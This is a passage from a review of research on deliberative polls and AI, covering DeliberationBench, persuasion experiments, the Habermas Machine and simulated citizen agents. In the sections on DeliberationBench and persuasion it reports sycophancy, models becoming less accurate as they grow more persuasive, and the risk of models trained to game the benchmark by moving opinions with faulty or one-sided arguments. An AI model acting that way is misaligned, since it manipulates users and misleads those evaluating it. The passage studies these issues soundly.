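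Connie Rosati makes a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which is that how information affects people depends on their character. A cautious person and an adventurous one can respond quite differently to the same facts about a risky career. To appreciate every fact fully, an ideal adviser would need a personality capable of responding in all these ways. But the adviser would then be very unlike the original person, who could reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should count as their own.

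In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith extends the worry to reflection itself. Different ways of improving someone's thinking may lead to different conclusions. Even the order in which a person hears the same arguments could matter, since an early argument can change how a later one seems. If one order makes someone a committed egalitarian and another makes them a committed libertarian, each version of the person may be satisfied with their own conclusion. Asking an idealized version of the person which order was better doesn't help, because someone first has to decide which idealized version to ask.

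This problem is deeper than Yudkowsky's spread if spread means only that we can't predict where someone's views would end up. Carlsmith argues that even perfect predictions would leave us with several answers and no fact about the person that makes one of them authoritative.

Deliberative polls offer only limited evidence on how often this happens. In New Haven, the groups that discussed tax sharing first ended with almost the same average opinion on it as the groups that discussed it second. On the airport, the two sets of groups ended further apart than they began, though chance could explain some of that. The experiment varied only the order of the topics, so a better test of Carlsmith's worry would give people the same arguments about one topic in different orders and follow them until their views stopped changing.

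These objections don't rule out smaller claims. Australians who stopped believing that a republic would have to change the flag were better informed, and we can say so without finding an ideal standpoint. If every reasonable way of learning more led people away from an opinion, that would be a good reason to doubt it, even if different ways led them to different new opinions. Deliberation could then show that some views don't survive scrutiny without showing which view people would finally adopt.

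### Authority from a fair procedure

Defenders of deliberation can also reply that its authority doesn't depend on always reaching the same endpoint. People who have to make a decision together may have good reason to accept the result of a fair procedure, even though the same procedure could have produced a different result. Rawls gives the example of gambling. If a series of bets is fair and everyone enters it freely, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, and there is no independent standard for who should have won.

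On this view, Ontario and British Columbia could each have had reason to take its own assembly's recommendation seriously, even though the two assemblies chose different electoral systems. Fishkin and Luskin's definition of good deliberation also fits this reply, because it concerns the conditions of discussion rather than its conclusions.

But fairness can't be the whole explanation, because tossing a coin is also fair. The philosopher David Estlund argues that we need a further reason to prefer a vote or a discussion to a coin toss. The natural answer is that deliberation responds to reasons, so its outcome depends on evidence and on what matters to the people involved. Whether a particular event does this is partly an empirical question, so knowledge tests and the DRI are still useful even if there is no final opinion for them to detect.

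The reply also supports a narrower conclusion than those often drawn from deliberative polls. A fair procedure can give a community a reason to adopt a policy, but it doesn't show that members who didn't take part would have come to want it. Some of them might have reached another view after an equally fair discussion. They may still have a duty to accept the decision, as people do after losing an election, particularly if they had a say in setting up the procedure and can reopen the question later. An outsider who applied the same result to a different population could not appeal to that duty.

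## People who deliberate with or through a language model

Like a deliberative poll, a chatbot can supply facts, raise objections and answer questions, but it lacks the poll's vetted booklet, moderator and small-group discussion with strangers. If opinions move the same way in both settings, the features unique to the poll can't be the whole cause.

*DeliberationBench*, which Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx published in March 2026, tests this with 4,088 Americans.

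### Sixty-five proposals and six models

The researchers took 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, in which 2,460 Americans took part. Twenty-nine of the proposals came from the three America in One Room polls and covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 came from Meta's 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave. The researchers left out immigration, the issue on which Republicans had moved most, because the relevant facts had changed since the 2019 poll.

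Participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate proposals on one of twelve topics. They then chatted with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The study randomly assigned each person a topic, a model and either the discussion or the control group. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the control group talked about travel.

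The models' only instruction in the policy conversations was to keep their name and maker secret, and they were not given a side to argue. Participants could edit a ready-made first message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants then rated the proposals again.

About 44 percent of those who had discussed a policy topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room questions and 1.30 on the Meta questions. These are gross changes, so some of the movement is only inconsistent answering.

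The main test compares each proposal's net change, or average shift, after the conversations with its net change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the conversations, both for the America in One Room questions (p = 0.02) and for the Meta questions (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

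### The strength of the association

The p-values and the numbers of proposals allow a rough estimate of the correlations, although a p-value measures how easily chance could produce a result, not how strong it is. If each proposal counts as a separate observation, p = 0.02 with 29 proposals corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, and p = 0.01 with 36 proposals to about 0.42. The polls' shifts would then account for a little under a fifth of the variation in the conversations' shifts. These figures are only a guide, because the same people rated the proposals on each topic, so those proposals are not separate observations.

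The true association is probably stronger, since both sets of shifts contain sampling noise, which weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of variation in the two sets of shifts that are not due to noise. If both were 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.42 would imply a true correlation of 0.6.

The correlation can be positive even if some proposals gained support in the polls and lost it after the conversations. If three proposals gained 1, 2 and 3 points in a poll and changed by −0.2, 0 and +0.2 points after the conversations, the correlation would be perfect. The correlation also doesn't measure how far opinions moved. The conversations could have moved opinions a tenth as far as the polls did, and the two sets of changes could still be strongly correlated.

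The control group, who talked about travel, is evidence against some simple explanations of the association. For example, people tend to give less extreme answers the second time they are asked, which could push the same proposals up or down in both studies. If that were the cause, the control group should have shown the association too, and it did not. But the control group was a third the size of the other group, so its averages were noisier and a weak association would have been easy to miss.

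### Why the direction might recur

The experiment is good evidence that opinions move in partly the same direction with different people, years later and by a different method. No charismatic panellist or chance mix of people at a table could have affected both studies, so in this respect the conversations are more independent of the original polls than the eight Texas polls were of one another.

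They are not fully independent. The questions had the same wording, and the models learned from a great deal of published policy writing, which very likely included the kind of expert sources the booklets relied on and perhaps the booklets themselves. If experts generally lean one way on the corporate tax rate, a booklet and a chatbot could both pass on that leaning.

*DeliberationBench* acknowledges that the mechanisms may differ even where opinions move in the same direction. Its main test compares opinions before and after a conversation. It doesn't measure whether people learned anything or whether their policy views fitted their values better afterwards, so it can't show that the new opinions were more reflective.

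### Opinions that did not converge

The two studies' results differ on the spread of opinion. After the conversations, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room questions and by 0.10 on the Meta questions, where deliberation had lowered it by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but widened by 0.03 points after the conversations, a change indistinguishable from zero.

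The standard deviation of people's answers rose significantly from before to after the conversations, but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). It is therefore safer to conclude that the conversations failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart. Dispersion can also rise during deliberation, as Goyal and colleagues found in Meta's 2022 poll.

Averages can move in the same direction while the spread moves in opposite ones. Suppose four people rate a proposal:

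| | Before | After a poll | After a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Person 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The average rises by half a point both times. In the poll, most of the rise comes from opponents who have heard the case for the proposal, while with the chatbot it comes from supporters who have become keener. A benchmark that uses only averages would score these two results the same.

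The researchers suggest that sycophancy may explain the missing convergence, though their analysis doesn't confirm this. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, which a stranger with opposing politics is less likely to do. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which sycophantic models made people more confident, and more confident people might well move from 8 to 9.

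*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, reports depolarizing effects. The study measured sycophancy in an ordinary AI model and then examined how talking to it affected people's decisions. One concern it considered was that users would follow an agreeable model further in the direction they already leaned. The study looked at decisions rather than ratings of public policy, so its finding and the earlier one can both be true, but a sycophantic model evidently doesn't always make people more extreme.

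In *DeliberationBench*, the association with the polls also held among groups defined by party and by initial opinion. Sycophancy does not easily explain this result either. If the models had only echoed their users, there would be little reason to expect people who began on opposite sides to show the polls' pattern of shifts.

A simpler possible explanation is that the user's questions determine which arguments come up in a chat. Someone who favours a wealth tax may ask how it would work, while an opponent asks how the rich would avoid it. Each could get an honest answer and leave with more reasons for their own view. In a deliberative poll, the moderator makes sure both people hear both answers. Researchers could separate this explanation from the models' agreeableness by giving the models a list of opposing arguments to raise in every conversation, without otherwise changing how agreeable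 they are.

The six models had similar influence, although users rated them quite differently. People found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences in influence.

### A standard that should not become a target

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose deliberative polls as a standard because people who disagree about policy might still agree on a fair process for changing minds. They assume that opinion changes in the polls come mainly from good influences, such as information and reflection, and that a different random sample would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way.

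The Texas polls give the second assumption some support, but the groups there moved by different amounts, which is a reason not to demand a close match. Kroner Dale and colleagues agree that a correlation of one is not the goal, but they would be concerned by a zero or, especially, a negative correlation.

They also warn developers not to train models to score well. A model can move people in the "right" direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side, and training would reward this because the score depends on where opinions end up. A model could also do better than the poll, for instance by correcting an error in a booklet, and would then get a lower score.

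*DeliberationBench* recommends special scrutiny where a model's divergence from the polls would benefit the company that made it. This check is limited for the Meta questions because Meta sponsored the original forum and made one of the six models. If the forum's design had nudged participants toward accepting a practice that suits chatbot companies, a model that nudged its users the same way would pass the check.

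### Models told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied models told to argue for a side. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers assigned the model's position from a list that balanced liberal and conservative positions. The conversations averaged nine minutes, about as long as those in the American experiment.

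In the British study, the models moved opinions toward the assigned position by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, compared with a control group. This is a net shift toward one side, while the 0.94 points out of 10 in the American experiment is a gross change, so the two figures are not equivalent even though they match in size. *DeliberationBench* describes its own effects as modest by comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a shift of 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

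Much of the persuasion came from facts, or apparent facts. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide information was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

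Models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81 percent of their claims were accurate, compared with about 70 percent in the most persuasive setting, where they made about 22 claims per conversation rather than the average of fewer than six. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arose because models that make many claims run out of good ones.

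These results make it harder to treat a change of opinion as evidence of reflection. Information moved people toward whichever side the researchers had assigned to the model, so the direction depended on who selected the facts. People in deliberative polls also respond to information, which is usually counted in the polls' favour, but the briefing booklet in the Manchester crime poll raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A lasting change is not a reliable sign of reflection either. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained, although the model had argued for an assigned side.

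The experiment also compared conversation with a 200-word written message. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. A conversation lets people raise their own objections and get answers, but it takes longer and contains more claims than a short message.

A model trained to reproduce the results of deliberative polls would be a persuader of this kind, arguing for whichever side the poll results favored. It could be very effective, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models are now more persuasive than skilled people.

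### The Habermas Machine

An earlier paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested a system that uses a language model to mediate between people. Google DeepMind built the system and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK.

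Participants worked in groups of about five and never spoke to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the process took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election selected the best drafts.
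3. The members ranked these drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members ranked again.

The system's only goal was to write statements that the group would endorse. In a direct comparison, members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive but were not professionals.

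To find out whether opinions changed too, Tessler and colleagues calculated

group agreement = |percentage who agree − percentage who disagree|

The agreement score rose by about eight points on average. A group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60, so the same average rise would result if one group in five moved from the first split to the second and the rest did not change. In another set of groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change, so exposure to other views was not enough to produce the rise. The effect may come more from mediation than from the language model, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won.

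Opinions converged with the Habermas Machine but not in *DeliberationBench*. Whether language models unite or divide people seems to depend on how they are used. A private chat lets each user pursue their own questions, while the Habermas Machine shows everyone the same compromise and asks them to improve it.

Opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, with the larger side growing in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the smaller side in 20 to 26 percent. Yet the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36 percent, although minority members made up only 29 percent of divided groups on average. People may have moved toward the majority because its arguments were better or because they learned from the statement where the group stood.

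### Shared shifts without a booklet

Tessler and colleagues also recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. Every group considered the same nine questions in three weekly online sessions. The sessions had no experts or briefing materials, so this "virtual citizens' assembly" had only the discussion stage of a real one.

Opinions moved in a consistent direction across groups on five of the nine questions:

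| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The first row resembles a result from the Manchester poll nearly thirty years earlier, in which participants also became less keen on prison. The striking facts about British prison numbers in the Manchester booklet could have caused that shift, but participants here were given no facts beyond those in their own paragraphs and the text the machine produced from them. The move toward accepting more asylum seekers resembles the shift on refugees in America in One Room.

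However, all five shifts were toward agreeing with the statement. The same pattern would appear if people generally became more agreeable during a cooperative exercise, although opinions on Brexit didn't change. The shifts are also raw before-and-after changes from an exploratory analysis, and the evidence for the last three was marginal. The researchers checked whether groups moved further toward agreement when the machine's statements leaned that way and found no significant link, so bias in the model is a less likely explanation but still a possible one.

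### Endorsing a statement and believing it

People can endorse a group statement without changing their minds. In the main experiments, participants reported no change of view in 60 percent of rounds, but in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their original paragraph did. Some had presumably found better wording for what they already thought.

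*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they hold them as deep personal beliefs. This common ground is useful to a group that has to act together, but it is weaker evidence of what each member would think on reflection.

Critics have objected to the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that this goal may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because he did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine people's rankings all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and his co-authors had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that a statement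 can record a range of opinions and that members may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

Some people may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A mini-public mediated by a language model could therefore lose AI sceptics before it began, and even fair drafting would not restore their missing views.

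Participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main remaining limit on how far deliberation can scale, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would work only if the representatives' positions changed in the same way the people's own views would.

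## Language-model agents that simulate a deliberating public

Proposals for AI systems to deliberate in people's place are older than *Habermolt*. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) noted that chatbots face millions of questions that depend on values, such as how to answer someone who asks about abortion, while one real mini-public can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He suggested that developers collect such questions, pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on some of them, and record the discussions. They would then train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. Copies of the model with different backgrounds would deliberate on new questions and settle each answer by a vote or a negotiated compromise. Leike wanted a cheap approximation for questions no assembly would ever consider.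 People would still make the important decisions, and real mini-publics would serve as a regular check. He saw the plan as a concrete step toward Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, although it would capture only present values, so developers would have to record new deliberations if people's moral views changed.

A model can also write a discussion of quarantine rules in minutes, while organisers need months to convene a citizens' assembly. In an epidemic, a health official could send a summary of the simulated discussion to the communities most affected and ask them what it leaves out. Trainee moderators could practise on simulated groups. Neither use requires the simulation to predict what a real group would conclude, because the communities check the summary and the trainees are only learning to moderate. A simulation has to be much more accurate if developers use it to decide what an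 AI system should value.

The researchers behind *Utility Engineering* (2025) use simulated citizens in this way. They take pairs of possible outcomes and give a model profiles drawn from census data, with details such as age, gender and occupation. Each simulated citizen votes for one outcome in each pair, and the votes give a training target:

target probability = votes for the first outcome ÷ all votes

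The researchers assign profiles to simulated citizens and collect their votes. If 70 of 100 prefer the first outcome, the researchers train an AI system to prefer it with a probability of 0.7. The simulated citizens vote without any discussion, so the procedure is closer to a simulated opinion poll than to a citizen assembly, which is what the researchers call it. Any error in the simulated opinions carries over into the system's values.

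### Simulated citizens and national surveys

Chaemin Jang and colleagues, in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, began by testing the opinions that simulated citizens hold before any discussion. They used 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. A language model answered as each of these people, which makes it a persona agent. The agents chose between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. These are the percentages choosing the first position on five of the questions, using the model GPT-6-sol:

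| First position | Persona agents | Model with no persona | National survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before economic growth | 90 | 100 | 68 |
| Use stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 43 | 18 | 54 |
| Adapt to climate change before switching to clean energy | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Support families through tax benefits instead of cash | 11 | 0 | 56 |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans | 98 | 49 | 53 |

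Across all eight questions, the agents' answers differed from the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points. For the five other models, the difference was 23 to 31 points. A separate test with 256 fictional Americans gave similar errors. For example, 97 percent of the GPT-6-sol agents took the first position on abortion, compared with 61 percent in a Pew Research Center survey.

The agents were also too similar to one another. Jang and colleagues gave them the original Korean environmental questions, which had eight or nine options. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people matched in the same way.

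The agents also did not reproduce differences between demographic groups, such as younger and older people. In 110 comparisons, the GPT-6-sol agents matched the survey on which group was more favourable in 49 and reversed the order in 51. The other 10 were ties.

Adding demographic details reduced the model's average error, but adding the life story didn't reduce it further. The error was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the person's sex, age, education and region, and 31 with the life story added. The life stories were fictional too, so this doesn't show what a real person's account of their life would add.

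A simulation could start from the wrong opinions and still predict how opinions change, just as a scale that reads two kilograms too heavy can still measure weight loss. To test whether simulated deliberation does this, researchers have to compare the changes it predicts with those in real deliberations.

### Debates and sealed monologues

Jang and colleagues put the agents in rooms of six, with three on each side. In each of three rounds, every agent read everything said so far and added a few sentences. The researchers privately asked each agent which side it was on before the debate and after each round.

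The debates looked like deliberation. Between 35 and 50 percent of agents changed sides, and an even split became a clear majority on six of the seven questions that had enough agents on both sides. Agents responded to one another more often as the debate went on, and they nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave.

The researchers then repeated the exercise as a sealed monologue, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. Every room in both conditions began with three agents on each side. By the end, the average numbers supporting the first position, using GPT-6-sol, were:

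| First position | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before clean energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare support before better school curricula | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Looser limits on housing loans | 5.70 | 5.55 |

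On most questions, agents that wrote arguments alone ended up with nearly the same opinions as agents that discussed the question in a group. The pattern was similar in five of the six models. Asking the agents the same question again without letting them write arguments changed only 16 percent of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the groups close to an even split. Most of the change in opinion therefore seems to come from agents writing arguments and then reading what they wrote.

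Equal averages could hide some influence, since other agents might push opinion up in one room and down in another. To check, Jang and colleagues ran the monologues twice. The difference between debates and monologues was larger than the difference between the two sets of monologues, by about a third of an agent per room. So GPT-6-sol's agents influenced one another a little, mainly on penalties, the only question that had divided them before the debate.

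The rooms' starting opinions often made little difference to the result. On six of seven questions, rooms that began unanimously for the first position, unanimously against it or evenly split all ended close together. In some GPT-6-luna rooms, all six agents first preferred better school curricula to more childcare support, and all six ended up preferring childcare. This is very unlike the human evidence. Sunstein's work on group polarization predicts that six people who agree will become more convinced, and in the American budget discussions people moved toward the views of others at their table.

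Taubenfeld and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in 2024 in debates between simulated partisans. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, the debaters drifted toward the underlying model's stance, whatever persona they had.

Groups with opposite starting points reached the same conclusion, but this is not strong evidence of coherence in Yudkowsky's sense, because every agent in a room was a copy of the same model. The model's leanings affect every room, so a hundred simulated rooms do not provide a hundred independent observations. Repeating a deliberative poll with the same booklet has a similar weakness, but at least the participants are different people.

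### One line that stops agents changing their minds

In the debates above, nobody reminded the agents which side they had chosen. Jang and colleagues added one line to each agent's first prompt, telling it which side it supported. The share of agents that changed sides then fell from 48 percent to zero with GPT-6-sol, and from 40–50 percent to 1–15 percent with the other models.

People who declared a position at the start also changed least in the Geneva experiment on political rights for foreigners, but the agents may have kept to their side because they read the line as an order to do so. A further test suggests that their own speeches then kept them from changing. When agents had argued for their side in an opening speech, none changed. But when the researchers hid the agents' own speeches from them before asking for their final position, 47 percent ended on the other side. Hiding an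 ally's speech made no difference.

A researcher can therefore make about half the agents change their minds, or almost none, by including or leaving out one sentence. Neither version is obviously more realistic, because real people remember what they used to think and sometimes change their minds anyway. Researchers could choose the wording that best reproduces a past poll, but they would need to test it on other polls to know whether it predicts anything.

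Reading the transcripts doesn't help to decide between the versions. Two other language models rated the debates for qualities such as justification and respect, and they scored rooms where no agent changed sides at least as high as rooms where nearly half did. The ratings are rough, since two human raters agreed only weakly on how well agents had justified their views, but they don't support treating a well-argued transcript as evidence that anyone was persuaded.

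### The Shin-Kori panel, real and simulated

The 2017 poll on South Korea's Shin-Kori reactors allows a more direct test because a real panel answered the same question at several stages. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0 percent wanted to resume construction at the first survey, 59.3 percent after they had received study materials and heard presentations, and 59.2 percent after the final three-day session.

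These figures seem to show that deliberation changed almost nothing, but they leave out the undecided. In the first survey, 35.8 percent of the panel had no settled view, and by the end only 3.3 percent did. Combining these figures with the shares above gives a different picture:

| Position | First survey | Final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 57.2% |
| Halt construction | 27.6% | 39.5% |
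| Undecided | 35.8% | 3.3% |

Support for resuming rose by about 21 points and support for halting by about 12. At least nearly a third of the panel therefore went from no settled view to taking a side. The balance between the sides stayed the same either because newly decided people joined both in roughly the existing proportions, or because people also switched sides and the changes cancelled out. Individual answers from the later surveys are not public, so nobody outside the committee that ran the poll can tell which explanation is right.

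To simulate the panel, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey. Each agent received a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The researchers chose the records to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's arguments, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows the percentage for resuming construction among those that took a side:

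| | First survey | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate, real position restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
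| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

In the ordinary debates, all six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's recommendation. Their final support for continuing construction was 10 to 29 points below the panel's. A forecast that repeated the first survey result would have missed by only 2.2 points.

The agents did better at telling groups apart. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in the first survey, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. They did much better than in the national surveys, perhaps because these agents had a party affiliation and the future of nuclear power was a party-political issue. But their average error within groups was still 10 to 32 points.

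Part of the error after the information stage may come from the summaries the agents read, which Jang and colleagues wrote themselves. The real panel had far more material. The summary for halting construction warned that a nuclear accident could not be undone and that 3.8 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the site. If this summary made a stronger case than the panel heard, the agents had more reason than the panel to turn against construction. The summaries can't explain the errors in the first survey, which the agents answered before reading anything.

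For the final column, the researchers told each agent how its real respondent had answered the first survey. Five of the six models then ended with a narrow majority for resuming construction. But this improvement came mostly from being given those answers. When an agent's own view after reading the summaries differed from its respondent's, the agent ended on the respondent's side in 88 to 100 percent of cases.

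The researchers also tested whether the source of an argument mattered by showing each agent the same argument against its position and changing only the label. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own last statement, 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when it was labeled as an expert's and 18 percent when it was labeled as another participant's. In all six models, agents were less likely to switch when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. This would help explain why debates and monologues led to similar final opinions.

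Ignorance of the real result doesn't explain the models' failure to match it. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. In case this knowledge was affecting the agents, another run gave the reactors and places near them fictional names. No model's result moved more than two points closer to the panel's, and GPT-6-luna's final share for resuming construction fell from 45.0 to 18.7 percent. A simulation that depends so heavily on names is hard to trust, although real citizens might also respond differently to an unfamiliar place.

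### Twelve citizens' assembly topics

A single poll could be unrepresentative, so evidence from more topics is useful. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,980 simulations with groups of five agents. They covered 12 topics from real mini-publics, 11 arrangements of models and three sets of instructions, with five runs of each combination. The first set of instructions told agents only to deliberate. The second asked them to give reasons, consider other perspectives and work toward a shared understanding. Under the third, agents answered the survey twice without any discussion, as a control.

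The main measure was the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which rises as people's level of agreement on the considerations more closely matches their level of agreement on the policies. With the fuller instructions, simulated deliberation raised the index by 0.029 compared with the control runs, while in the real groups it rose by 0.099. The simulated gain may be zero, since the range of plausible values, allowing for the small number of topics, runs from −0.004 to 0.076.

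The gap between people and agents is less certain than the two figures suggest. The human gain is a before-and-after change, with no control group's change subtracted. The agents were also shown all their earlier ratings and rankings before giving new ones in the second survey. Given how much reminders of an earlier position affected the agents in the Korean debates, this could have made the agents change their answers less than people filling in a fresh questionnaire would.

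The agents did best on practical questions. The index rose by about 0.24 on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner suggests that deliberation between agents fails where values are most in dispute. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only 12 topics.

The lack of variety among agents is a firmer result. Flechtner measured how far apart each pair of group members was across all their survey answers, and averaged the distances:

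| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| Agents, short instructions | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |
| Agents, full instructions | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |

The agents began with about a third as much variety as the humans, and mixing models from different companies raised the starting figure for variety to only about 9.5. The agents had little disagreement to resolve. In the transcripts, they rarely defended incompatible positions and tended to develop different parts of a plan they all accepted. On a common measure of how respectful and well-reasoned a discussion is, they scored almost as high as people in the 2009 Europe-wide deliberative poll.

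Flechtner also emphasises that people's opinions moved closer together while the agents' moved slightly apart. This is weaker evidence, because agents that start with similar opinions have little room to converge. People don't always converge either, as disagreement grew on many questions in Meta's 2022 poll.

### Giving agents real people's values

If the agents agree too much because they receive identical instructions, more varied personas might help. Flechtner tested this in a pilot with 60 deliberations on three topics. He divided real participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations, and had a language model turn each cluster into a description of a person's values. Each group had one agent per cluster.

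The average distance between agents rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve (it changed by −0.058, which could easily be chance). Agreement about the considerations rose by 0.066, similar to the 0.077 rise among people on the same topics. Agreement about policies barely changed (−0.008), whereas among people it rose by 0.104.

The figures don't establish Flechtner's interpretation that the agents adjusted their values to suit their policies, the reverse of what people do. The index measures how well agents' considerations match their policies, so such an adjustment should have raised it. The agents' policy rankings didn't become more alike, but that may simply be because each agent had instructions to adopt its viewpoint consistently in both the surveys and the discussion.

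The design also gave rare opinions too much weight. On one topic, the five clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 of the 29 real participants. The one participant in the smallest cluster therefore had as many seats in the simulated group as the 14 in the largest combined. A group like this is useful for studying how opposing views interact, but it doesn't represent the public.

Umbelino and Veri (2025) tested whether language models already answer like people who have deliberated. As Flechtner describes it, they compared 54 models with 526 people who had taken part in 24 deliberations. On the DRI scale, the models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases, but only 23 of the models were consistently worse than people. Newer models and those built for reasoning were not reliably better. The models had not deliberated or read any transcripts, so the study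 doesn't show what they could learn from a discussion.

### Real interviews, longer debates and trained models

Defenders of simulation can reply that none of these experiments tested it fairly. An agent given only someone's age, sex, province, occupation and party has very little information about that person. Leike expected demographic details to be inadequate because people who share them often disagree, so he wanted participants to write about the experiences that had shaped their views.

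Researchers could build each agent from a long interview with a real person. Such an agent would probably give that person's current opinions more accurately, since many of them would be in the transcript, but it might be no better at predicting how the person would respond to a new argument. The Shin-Kori agents came closer to the panel when they were given their respondents' real answers, but mostly by repeating them. A convincing test would be to interview people before a deliberative poll, build the agents, and compare each agent's changes in opinion with the same person's over the weekend.

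The simulated deliberation was also much shorter than the real one. The Shin-Kori panel had three days with experts and moderators, while the agents wrote a few sentences in each of three rounds. More time would let agents raise more arguments, but it could also move them further toward the model's own position if they keep discounting what others say and following their own earlier words. Researchers would need to run longer debates to find out which effect is stronger.

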